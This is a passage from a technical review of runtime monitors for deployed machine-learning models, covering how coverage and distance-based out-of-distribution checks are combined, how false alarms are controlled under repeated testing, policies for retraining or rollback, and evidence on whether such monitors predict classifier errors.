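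The checks are unlikely to be independent, since an image that looks unusual to one often looks unusual to the other. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is between 5% and 10% when either check can raise the alarm, and between 0% and 5% when both must agree, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Setting each check's false-alarm rate to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5% under either rule, whatever the overlap.

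However, a yes-or-no coverage check can't be set to flag 2.5% of ordinary inputs, because its rate depends on the training data. In the example with 200 rare states, it flags 2%, which leaves 3% for the distance check. If the coverage check alone flags more than 5%, the engineer has to merge bins, drop factors or accept more alarms.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for combining any number of scores, however they depend on each other. For two scores, and ignoring an adjustment for the size of the held-out set, the monitor raises an alarm if the smaller p-value is at most α/3 or both are at most 2α/3. At α = 5%, these limits are 1.7% and 3.3%, so two moderately unusual scores can together trigger an alarm when neither would alone.

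In one test on an image classifier, a combination of 11 scores detected 97 to 98% of the images from each of four unfamiliar datasets, at a false alarm rate of 10%. Mahalanobis distance on one layer detected 83 to 91%. Part of the gain came from using more layers. On one dataset, Mahalanobis distances from five layers detected 96.9%, and the other six scores added only 0.1 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, however, the six scores raised detection from 87.9% to 97.1%. This supports combining different scores, but none of the 11 measured coverage of feature combinations.

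### Testing again and again

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. In the coverage example, an alarm at 20 new-state inputs would go off by chance about twice a month if the monitor checked a window every hour. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs on an endless stream. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied pipelines where one language model grades the output of another. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams without drift in two datasets, while a test designed for continuous use did so on 3%.

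There are two common ways to control false alarms from repeated testing. One sets the average time until a false alarm, for example a year, so a false alarm will eventually occur. The other limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The first guarantee is weaker, but it is probably enough when someone only has to look at a chart after an alarm. If an alarm shuts down a service, the stronger guarantee may be worth the slower detection.

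*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains the stronger guarantee as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each input, bets that the stream has changed. The bets must not be profitable on average if the stream hasn't changed. In that case, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so for α = 5% the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

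Coverage is well suited to such bets. For example, if the baseline rate of inputs in new states is 2%, the gambler can bet that it has doubled to 4%. An input in a new state then multiplies the wealth by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and any other input multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 = 0.98. Without drift, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate really is 4%, the wealth grows by about 0.8% per input and takes around 380 inputs to reach 20. But the baseline is only an estimate, and if the true rate without drift is 2.2%, the bet becomes favourable and the guarantee fails. Setting the baseline somewhat above the estimate would be safer.

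For distance, the bets are on how each new score ranks among the reference scores. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) warns against adding live scores to the reference, because scores from after a change would make later ones look normal. Liu and colleagues keep the reference fixed and apply a small penalty to each bet to account for the reference's sampling error.

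A long quiet period can make such tests slow, because the gambler loses money on bets while nothing happens. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method's median delay grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary inputs. Their own method divides the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times. It was two to five times faster at detecting changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs. They also prove that some extra delay is unavoidable and must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

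These guarantees assume that ordinary inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but this is often false in practice. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a betting test to monitor a program that corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. At α = 5%, at most about seven of 135 runs on unaltered real data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable data, the same test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct, since nobody had established that those data were free of drift. But the test also raised alarms in all 60 runs of the full system on artificial data with no drift, where the system's own adjustments had made its scores dependent on one another.

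The automatic response to each alarm caused the damage by making the program adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms raised the program's error to about 12 times that of the same program without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend counting alarms on clean data before relying on any guarantee. They also note that none of the alternative tests they discuss limits the harm from responding to a false alarm.

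### What to do with each kind of alarm

The responses in the table are a proposal based on what each measure can detect. Nobody appears to have tested them as a set.

| Coverage | Distance | Likely meaning | Response to the input | If such inputs keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Near | Familiar in both respects | Use the output | Keep checking a sample of labels, because correct answers can change while inputs do not |
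| Covered | Far | An extreme value in a wide bin, a faulty sensor or a condition nobody listed | Check the sensor, and withhold the output if an error would be costly | Look at examples, then add a factor or divide the bins |
| Uncovered | Near | A new combination that otherwise resembles known examples, or an accident of bin edges | Use the output with caution and record the missing combination | Test the model on that combination and collect more examples |
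| Uncovered | Far | New conditions | Switch to a fallback or a human | Stop using the model in those conditions until tests support it |

The third row needs the most judgement, because an input with a small distance can still contain many new combinations. A medical device or a vehicle should probably treat such an input like one in the last row unless someone has tested those combinations.

The response can also depend on the size of the score. Farhad and colleagues describe a SafeML workflow that relies on the model when the score is below the threshold, collects more data when the score is slightly above it, and calls an operator or takes another action when the score is far above it.

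When an alarm concerns a whole window, the team should investigate before changing the model. For medical systems, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing first for a change in the data and, if there is one, testing whether performance has fallen. Only then does the team identify the affected groups of patients, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. This order avoids unnecessary work in response to harmless shifts, a concern that Solozobov also raises. Few medical products seem ready for even the first step. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

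### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed policy. It retrains the model only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the examples in the planned training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as five percentage points. If drift is present but another condition fails, the policy alerts a human and keeps the current model. The study's detectors monitored the model's errors, so they needed labels. An alarm from coverage or distance could satisfy only the drift condition, so this policy would call for an alert until labels arrive.

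A retrained model then goes through a trial in which it handles 20% of the inputs at first and later all of them, while the old model stays available. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if the new one does no better than always guessing the most common class, or if the inputs look corrupted. After a rollback for corruption, the policy blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for a while or a time limit runs out.

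Sadeghian and colleagues compared this policy with six others on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. No policy was best overall. When one retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, policies that retrained readily were best or equal best on every stream. When retraining was weighted more heavily, the new policy did better than all three of periodic retraining, retraining at every detection and doing nothing on four streams. On each of these streams, this held only within a range of weights, which on one stream was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining.

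On the five streams with known dates of change, the policy retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every detection. But when retraining used few resources, it scored lower overall than that alternative on four of the five. It also adapted slowly. When labels arrived 800 inputs late, a full cycle of retraining and trial took about 6,390 inputs from the start of the drift, which was too long for streams that changed again sooner.

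The safeguards often did more harm than good. On a stream with subtle corruption, rollbacks occurred after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, yet the policy scored below both simpler retraining policies in all 30. Removing the trial, which also made rollback impossible, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams when retraining required few resources. The likely reason is that the trial rejected many new models that would have done better than the old one.

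## Do these measures predict when the model will be wrong?

A monitor that flags 10% of inputs at random will catch about 10% of the model's errors. A coverage or distance alarm is worth acting on only if errors are more common among the inputs it flags than among the rest. A measure can also be useful if it predicts that a model will do worse on a whole dataset from a new place, even if it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. The earliest study of set difference coverage offers this dataset-level evidence.

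### From Southern to Northern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) illustrated SDCC with the California aircraft images. The Southern set lacked 12% of the interactions in the Northern set, while the Northern set lacked only 2% of those in the Southern set. Accuracy fell only when a model trained on Southern images was used on Northern ones, which was the direction with more missing interactions. But this is one pair of datasets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of identifying the right direction.

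The October 2020 slides *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, by Cody, Adams and colleagues, show what the percentages count. The team divided each of 12 colour statistics, such as an image's average red and the variation in its brightness, into three bins and paired each bin with a label, "plane" or "no plane". That makes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible interactions, of which the Southern images contained 60 and the Northern images 67. Eight of the Northern interactions were missing from the South, all involving planes. Four of these pair "plane" with low red, low green, low blue and low brightness, so they describe much the same thing, a plane in a dark picture.

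A monitor in the field could not have found these gaps, because it would have had no labels. The Southern set contained dark pictures but none with planes, so a new dark picture would have looked familiar even if it showed a plane.

The missing interactions also affected very few images. When Cody, Adams and colleagues counted five-way interactions that included the label, 146 Northern images had at least one that was missing from the South. An image with a missing pair also has missing five-way interactions, so at most 146 images contained any of the eight pairs. The Southern model was about 93% accurate on the 10,849 Northern images, so it made roughly 760 errors. Even if it got all 146 wrong, around 600 errors were on images with no missing pair. The missing pairs therefore can't account for most of the errors, although SDCC may have shown that the North was different.

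According to the same slides, adding those 146 images to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining Northern images to 96%, compared with 95% after adding 146 random ones. However, the test set for the 96% figure excluded the 146 unusual images, which could by itself raise accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points. In a second run, with 157 images chosen without requiring the label, the figures were 97% and 95%. Based on these rounded figures, that gap is slightly too large to be explained by the exclusion alone.

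### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues compared accuracy on individual images in the 2022 experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each angle of rotation. They counted an image as uncovered if even one of its pairs of factor values was missing from the training data. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts and accuracies.

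| Rotation | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Images flagged | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 2% | 7% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 17% | 25% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 21% | 26% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 32% | 35% |

The table leaves out 75 degrees, where the published counts add up to 10,090 images, but the pattern there was the same (24% and 9%).

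The network was clearly less accurate on uncovered images at every angle. Yet most errors were on covered images, and at 90 degrees the check did little better than flagging images at random. At 60 degrees, passing the check was no reason to trust the output, because the network was right on only 31% of the images that passed.

The results would probably be worse in deployment, because two of the four factors come from the correct label, which a monitor wouldn't have. Suppose a rotated 4 lands in a region of the map where upright 4s never occur. The check flags the image because it is labeled a 4 but doesn't look like other 4s, which strongly suggests that the network will misread it.

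A looser version of the check gives some idea of how well it predicts errors without the label. It flagged every image in any region that contained at least one uncovered image, so the label helped choose the regions but not the images within them. At 15 degrees, accuracy was 96% on accepted images and 92% on flagged ones. At 75 and 90 degrees, accuracy was slightly higher on the flagged images.

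The results for whole datasets depend on the direction of comparison. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of the rotated images' interactions missing from the training data, which is the measure monitoring requires, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The reverse measure, the share of training interactions missing from the rotated images, rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.28. Every rotated set had 10,000 images, so sample size doesn't explain the rise. But any quantity that grows with the angle would show the same correlation with accuracy, and the correlation disappeared in early experiments that left out the map region.

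Cody, Lanus and colleagues present these results as a reply to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), which made two criticisms of coverage. The first was that natural inputs are a tiny part of the universe of possible combinations, most of which are artificial inputs that could fool a model. Cody, Lanus and colleagues reply that SDCC compares two sets of natural data and doesn't use the universe. The second criticism was that coverage had shown no correlation with the number of errors on natural inputs. They reply that SDCC did correlate with errors on the digits, and they write in their 2022 paper that these results "clearly falsify" the earlier experiments.

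The first reply is convincing. The second goes too far. The critics found no correlation for coverage of neurons inside a network, and the digit experiment doesn't refute that, because it measured coverage of four simple factors instead. The group is more cautious in its later metric-learning study (2023), where Cody and Freeman describe the usefulness of coverage metrics as "highly dataset-dependent".

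### Withholding one combination at a time

Covered and uncovered images can differ in many ways, so a difference in accuracy doesn't prove that the gap in the training data caused it. Systematic inclusion and exclusion, which Lanus and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by creating the gaps deliberately:

1. Build one test set that contains every interaction of interest.
2. Choose an interaction and build a training set without it, always of the same size.
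3. Train a new model from scratch with the same settings as the others.
4. Split the test set into images with and without the withheld interaction, and compare the model's performance on the two parts.
5. Repeat for the next interaction.

Images with a particular interaction might be harder for any model, so the experiment needs a control. When the training data did include the interactions, the same kind of split made no significant difference to precision (p = 0.42), recall (p = 0.90) or their combined score, F1 (p = 0.71).

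The models detected aircraft in RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images. The table gives each factor's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if withholding interactions had no effect.

| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
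| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Sensor angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Seven of the ten results are significant at the usual 5% level, including season for recall but not for precision. A simple correction for running ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which biome and hour still pass easily but resolution and season don't. The p-values don't measure how much performance was lost, and a high p-value for sensor angle doesn't prove that the angle never matters.

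This is still the best evidence that missing combinations can cause errors, because the researchers changed only the training data. It comes from one dataset and one task, so another detector would need its own experiment.

The main benefit of leaving weakly predictive factors out of a monitor is fewer pointless alarms. Five factors form ten pairs, four of which involve sensor angle. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of being new in an ordinary image, a monitor that checked all ten would flag 9.6% of ordinary images. Without sensor angle, it would flag 5.9%, and the alarms removed would be those with the weakest link to errors. If the effect of season is real, a gap in season coverage lowers recall rather than precision, so the model misses aircraft rather than making false detections. Season is therefore worth monitoring when a miss is the more serious mistake.

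Feature importance methods, which estimate how much a model relies on each feature, would avoid this retraining but may not be a reliable way to choose the factors. In the pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), feature importance did not predict which imbalances in the training data would affect performance. Adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

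Machine-learning researchers call this problem compositional generalisation. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines a compositional shift as one in which every attribute value is familiar but some combinations are new. In its example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test set also includes waterbirds on land.

Models sometimes handle combinations missing from their training data well and sometimes fail on most examples. *Complexity Induction* (August 2026) withheld two pairs of colour and shape from training in each of two set-ups, then tested whether a classifier built on the network's internal features could identify them. The classifier was right on 83.8% of yellow triangles, 74.3% of green circles, 70.7% of red circles and 10.4% of blue triangles. A coverage check on colour and shape would have treated all four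 pairs alike, because each was missing from training.

The hard cases may follow a pattern. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared pairs of attributes in several image datasets. Some pairs were much harder than others, and some were hard in more than one dataset. If that pattern holds in real applications, a monitor could give more weight to coverage gaps in the pairs that are usually hard.

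Whether a gap matters also depends on what the model has to predict. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) tested models on four attributes of objects. These are the results for one version of the training data.

| Attribute to identify | Accuracy, same distribution as training | Accuracy, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 98.0% | 91.2% |
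| Material | 96.9% | 87.8% |
| Colour | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| Shape | 99.6% | 0.6% |

An accuracy of 0.6% is far worse than guessing among a handful of shapes. The model must have consistently chosen a wrong shape, perhaps the one that usually appeared with that colour in training. It could still judge size and material, but a coverage alarm would be equally strong for all four tasks because it depends only on the inputs. The training method also matters, since randomly altering the objects' hue during training raised out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

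These experiments measured accuracy, and they leave open whether a distance score would have noticed the new combinations. There is some reason to fear that it would notice the wrong ones. Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, one for colour (0 for blue, 1 for red) and one for shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle). It has trained on blue circles at (0, 0), red circles at (1, 0) and red triangles at (1, 1), and now receives a blue triangle. There are two possibilities:

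- The network has learned colour and shape separately. It places the blue triangle at (0, 1), at a distance of 1 from the nearest training example. The distance check raises an alarm, although the network can identify the object correctly.
- The network has learned that blue things are circles. It places the blue triangle at (0, 0), exactly where the blue circles are. The network is wrong, and the distance is zero.

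In this example, the distance score flags the combination that the model handles correctly and accepts the one it gets wrong. This is a conjecture, not a published result, but *Complexity Induction* gives it some support by tracing the failure on blue triangles to the network's internal features rather than to the classifier that uses them. A coverage check that took colour and shape from another source would flag the blue triangle in both cases.

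### Judging a distance score by the errors it catches

The theoretical argument for distance is a bound on the model's error in a new environment, which Cody, Adams and colleagues cite in this form:

error in the new data ≤ error in the old data + distance between them + C

where C is a constant that depends on, among other things, how complex the model is. The bound is an upper limit, so a large distance allows more errors but doesn't imply them. A small distance is reassuring only if C is small too.

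In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. Most tests measure how well a monitor separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but users need it to separate correct outputs from wrong ones. These tasks differ because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one.

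To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by using their knowledge of which images were OOD. They did this for two networks and 27 unfamiliar datasets of three kinds: images of new classes; images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation; and adversarial images, which someone has changed slightly to fool a model.

New classes should be the easiest case, because every output for them is wrong. Even so, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because those occurred on familiar images. For the other two kinds of unfamiliar input, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, a moderate increase in brightness reduced accuracy by about 13%, but the network was still right more than 80% of the time. If those images count as OOD, at least four out of five of a perfect detector's alarms on them would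 be false.

The share of errors that such a detector catches also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar images, which is 500 errors, and on every image of a new class. If the test includes 10,000 new-class images, a perfect OOD detector, which flags all the new-class images and no familiar ones, catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If it includes 100, the same detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors a detector would catch in a deployment where such images are rare.

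Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, across all 54 combinations of network and dataset. How the monitors compared depended on whether the task was catching errors or recognising unfamiliar images. For example, a monitor that draws boxes around neuron values caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. High scores on OOD-detection benchmarks, such as those reported earlier for nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance, are therefore not enough to choose a monitor for catching errors.

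Distance is somewhat predictive of errors on familiar inputs. In tests by Hashemi and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance detected misclassified photographs much better than chance, but missed three quarters of them.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly strengthened the criticism. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further than Guérin and colleagues. They argue that detectors based on a model's features don't properly measure even whether an input is OOD, because being far in feature space is not the same as coming from a different distribution. They describe the resulting errors as irreducible and find that larger models, more data and training on known outliers don't remove the underlying problem.

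*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (March 2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026) argues for testing a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and notes that current metrics mostly treat them separately. Joint evaluation was therefore still not standard four years after Guérin and colleagues made their case.

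*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an April 2026 study of aircraft landing, evaluated its monitors by the errors they caught. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The model-scope monitor, which checks the network's internal features, was the best of the three on clean images, but it rejected 13% of the noisy ones, and the network was wrong on only 36% of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more errors.

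A likely reason is that this monitor examines only the runways the network detects. If noise makes the network miss the runway, there may be nothing for the monitor to reject. The simpler OOD monitor missed no errors there only because it rejected every image, including the 18% on which the network was right.

### Errors on familiar inputs

Coverage and distance measures cannot detect some errors. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. If a monitor uses all the training data as its reference, each of those images is at distance zero from a stored example, and none of its interactions is missing. No threshold would flag these images without also flagging every other input.

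Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps in the data from failures in training. In their example, a traffic sign is rare in the data, which a count of examples can reveal. But a model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose, even when the data includes images of that sign. An ordinary labelled test would expose this fault, but collecting more data or measuring coverage more finely wouldn't.

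Leaving misclassified training examples out of the reference data is a partial remedy for distance-based monitors. When Guérin and colleagues did this with the monitor that draws boxes around neuron values, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were right stayed at 68%. The same idea could work for coverage if an interaction counted as covered only when the model had correctly classified some training examples containing it, but this version is untested.

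### Coverage alone, distance alone and both

No known study compares interaction coverage alone, a distance score alone, and the two together on the same errors. The aircraft landing study is the closest recent comparison, but it used range checks instead of either measure.

The California slides of 2020 also come close to answering this question, because Cody, Adams and colleagues measured both coverage and distance on the same aircraft images. To measure distance, they compressed each image with a neural network, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the results, and calculated Kullback–Leibler divergences from the Southern data. They report that misclassified Northern images were farther from the Southern data than correctly classified ones.

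| Northern images | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| With a plane | −8.70 | −11.08 |
| Without a plane | −9.97 | −10.10 |

These figures are hard to interpret because a Kullback–Leibler divergence can't be negative and the slides don't explain the minus signs. The stated conclusion holds only if a more negative number means a greater distance. If so, distance separated missed planes from detected ones but was almost the same for right and wrong answers on images without a plane.

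Distance was also a poor predictor of accuracy for whole datasets. The average distance was −12.1 for the Northern images and −11.8 between different parts of the Southern set, with standard deviations of about 4. A monitor that compared these averages would probably not have raised an alarm, although accuracy in the North was five percentage points below the 98% target.

Both measures pointed to the same group, unusual Northern pictures of planes, so Cody, Adams and colleagues asked whether coverage and distance were describing the same phenomenon. They planned to pick out the images with missing interactions, calculate the distance of each and check for a correlation. If they found one, coverage could be used to select the images for which to calculate distances. Otherwise, the two measures might capture different dimensions of the operating envelope, and using both would describe it more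 accurately. The slides list this test as future work, and its result doesn't seem to have been published.
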